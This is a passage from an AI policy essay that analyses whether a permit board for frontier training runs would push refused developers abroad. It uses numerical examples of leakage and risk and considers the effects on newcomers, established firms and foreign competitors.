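Foreign developers may be careful too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that have published plans for handling severe risks. They include Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. A published plan doesn't prove that a company follows it, but that is true of American companies too. I therefore expect r to depend much more on the developer than on the country.

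### Refused applicants have the strongest reason to move

A refused developer stands to lose the whole run rather than a few weeks, so leakage should be much higher among refused applicants than among developers in general. The low leakage rates economists have measured in other industries are averages over companies that could mostly keep operating at home.

Suppose developers plan 100 runs and the board would refuse 10 of them. Four of the 90 acceptable runs and six of the 10 unacceptable ones move abroad. Only 10 percent of all planned runs have moved, but L, which counts only refused runs, is 0.6. If r is 2, the refusals have increased the risk by the equivalent of two runs, which is more than the 1.3 removed by reviewing the others.

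The refused runs also differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose seven of the 10 carry 0.4 units of risk each and the other three carry 2.4 each, for the same total of 10. If the three most dangerous runs move abroad, 7.2 units of risk remain, even if the developers are as careful there as they would have been at home. In the formula, r is then 2.4 only because the most dangerous runs moved. If training abroad also made those runs 40 percent more dangerous, the remaining risk would be about 10 units, and the permit would not have reduced it.

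The selection could also work the other way. The developers best able to move abroad may be experienced companies whose applications narrowly failed, while the most reckless applicants may find no one willing to rent them computing power. In that case, r could be below 1.

### Newcomers often can't afford to leave

A board would probably refuse inexperienced developers more often than established ones, and inexperienced developers usually have less money and fewer contacts. A startup that has just lost its permit is unlikely to get a long lease on a large cluster, and its investors may withdraw before it finds one.

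This could keep leakage low even though every refused applicant wants to move. Suppose the board refuses two established companies and eight newcomers. Both established companies move but only one newcomer can, so three of the 10 move and L is 0.3. If all 10 were newcomers with the same one-in-eight chance of moving, L would be about 0.13, and the gain would be 7.5 runs if r is 2.

Some new developers are rich, however. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company released Grok-3 less than two years later. A board that judged applicants by their record would have had little evidence about xAI, and refusing it a permit would not have left it short of money.

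The cost of entry is also falling. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could produce a similar model with a third as much. At the rental price used here, the cost would drop from about $620 million to $207 million. Chips should also become easier to find, since the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A lack of money and contracts may therefore hold back newcomers who are refused a permit for a few years, but it can't permanently replace laws that reach them.

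### Would there be fewer leading developers?

A permit could easily reduce the number of leading developers more in the United States than worldwide. If the board refuses three American newcomers and one of them moves to Malaysia, the United States loses three developers and the world loses two. If investors then put their money into a Paris startup that would otherwise have failed, the world loses only one.

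Some American companies would never form, because investors would be less willing to fund a company that might be refused a permit. Records of refused applications would not include these companies. Losing them would reduce risk if they would have been reckless, but a permit board can't know whether a company that never applied would have passed.

Established American companies would probably gain the most. A $5 million application adds about 2 percent to the rental cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, and half a percent to the cost of a run five times as large. These companies can also use their chips for other work during a review. While chips are scarce, established companies could rent those that a newcomer gives up after being refused a permit, so a refusal may change who trains a large model more than how much training takes place.

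That gives established companies a reason to support strict permits, though not all of their support is self-interested. According to IT之家, McCandlish said a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

The permit would benefit developers abroad that it does not cover and the owners of the clusters they rent. Chinese developers that publish free model weights are well placed to gain, since an American business that would have bought from a startup that was refused a permit could download one of their models instead. A rule on hosted models would limit this, except for businesses that can run the models on their own chips.

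Fewer developers would be easier for a regulator to watch, and they might feel less pressure to cut corners to keep up. Both advantages depend on where the remaining developers are. If the permit removes American newcomers while unscreened foreign rivals keep advancing, the approved companies will still face competition, and American officials will know less about the field than before.
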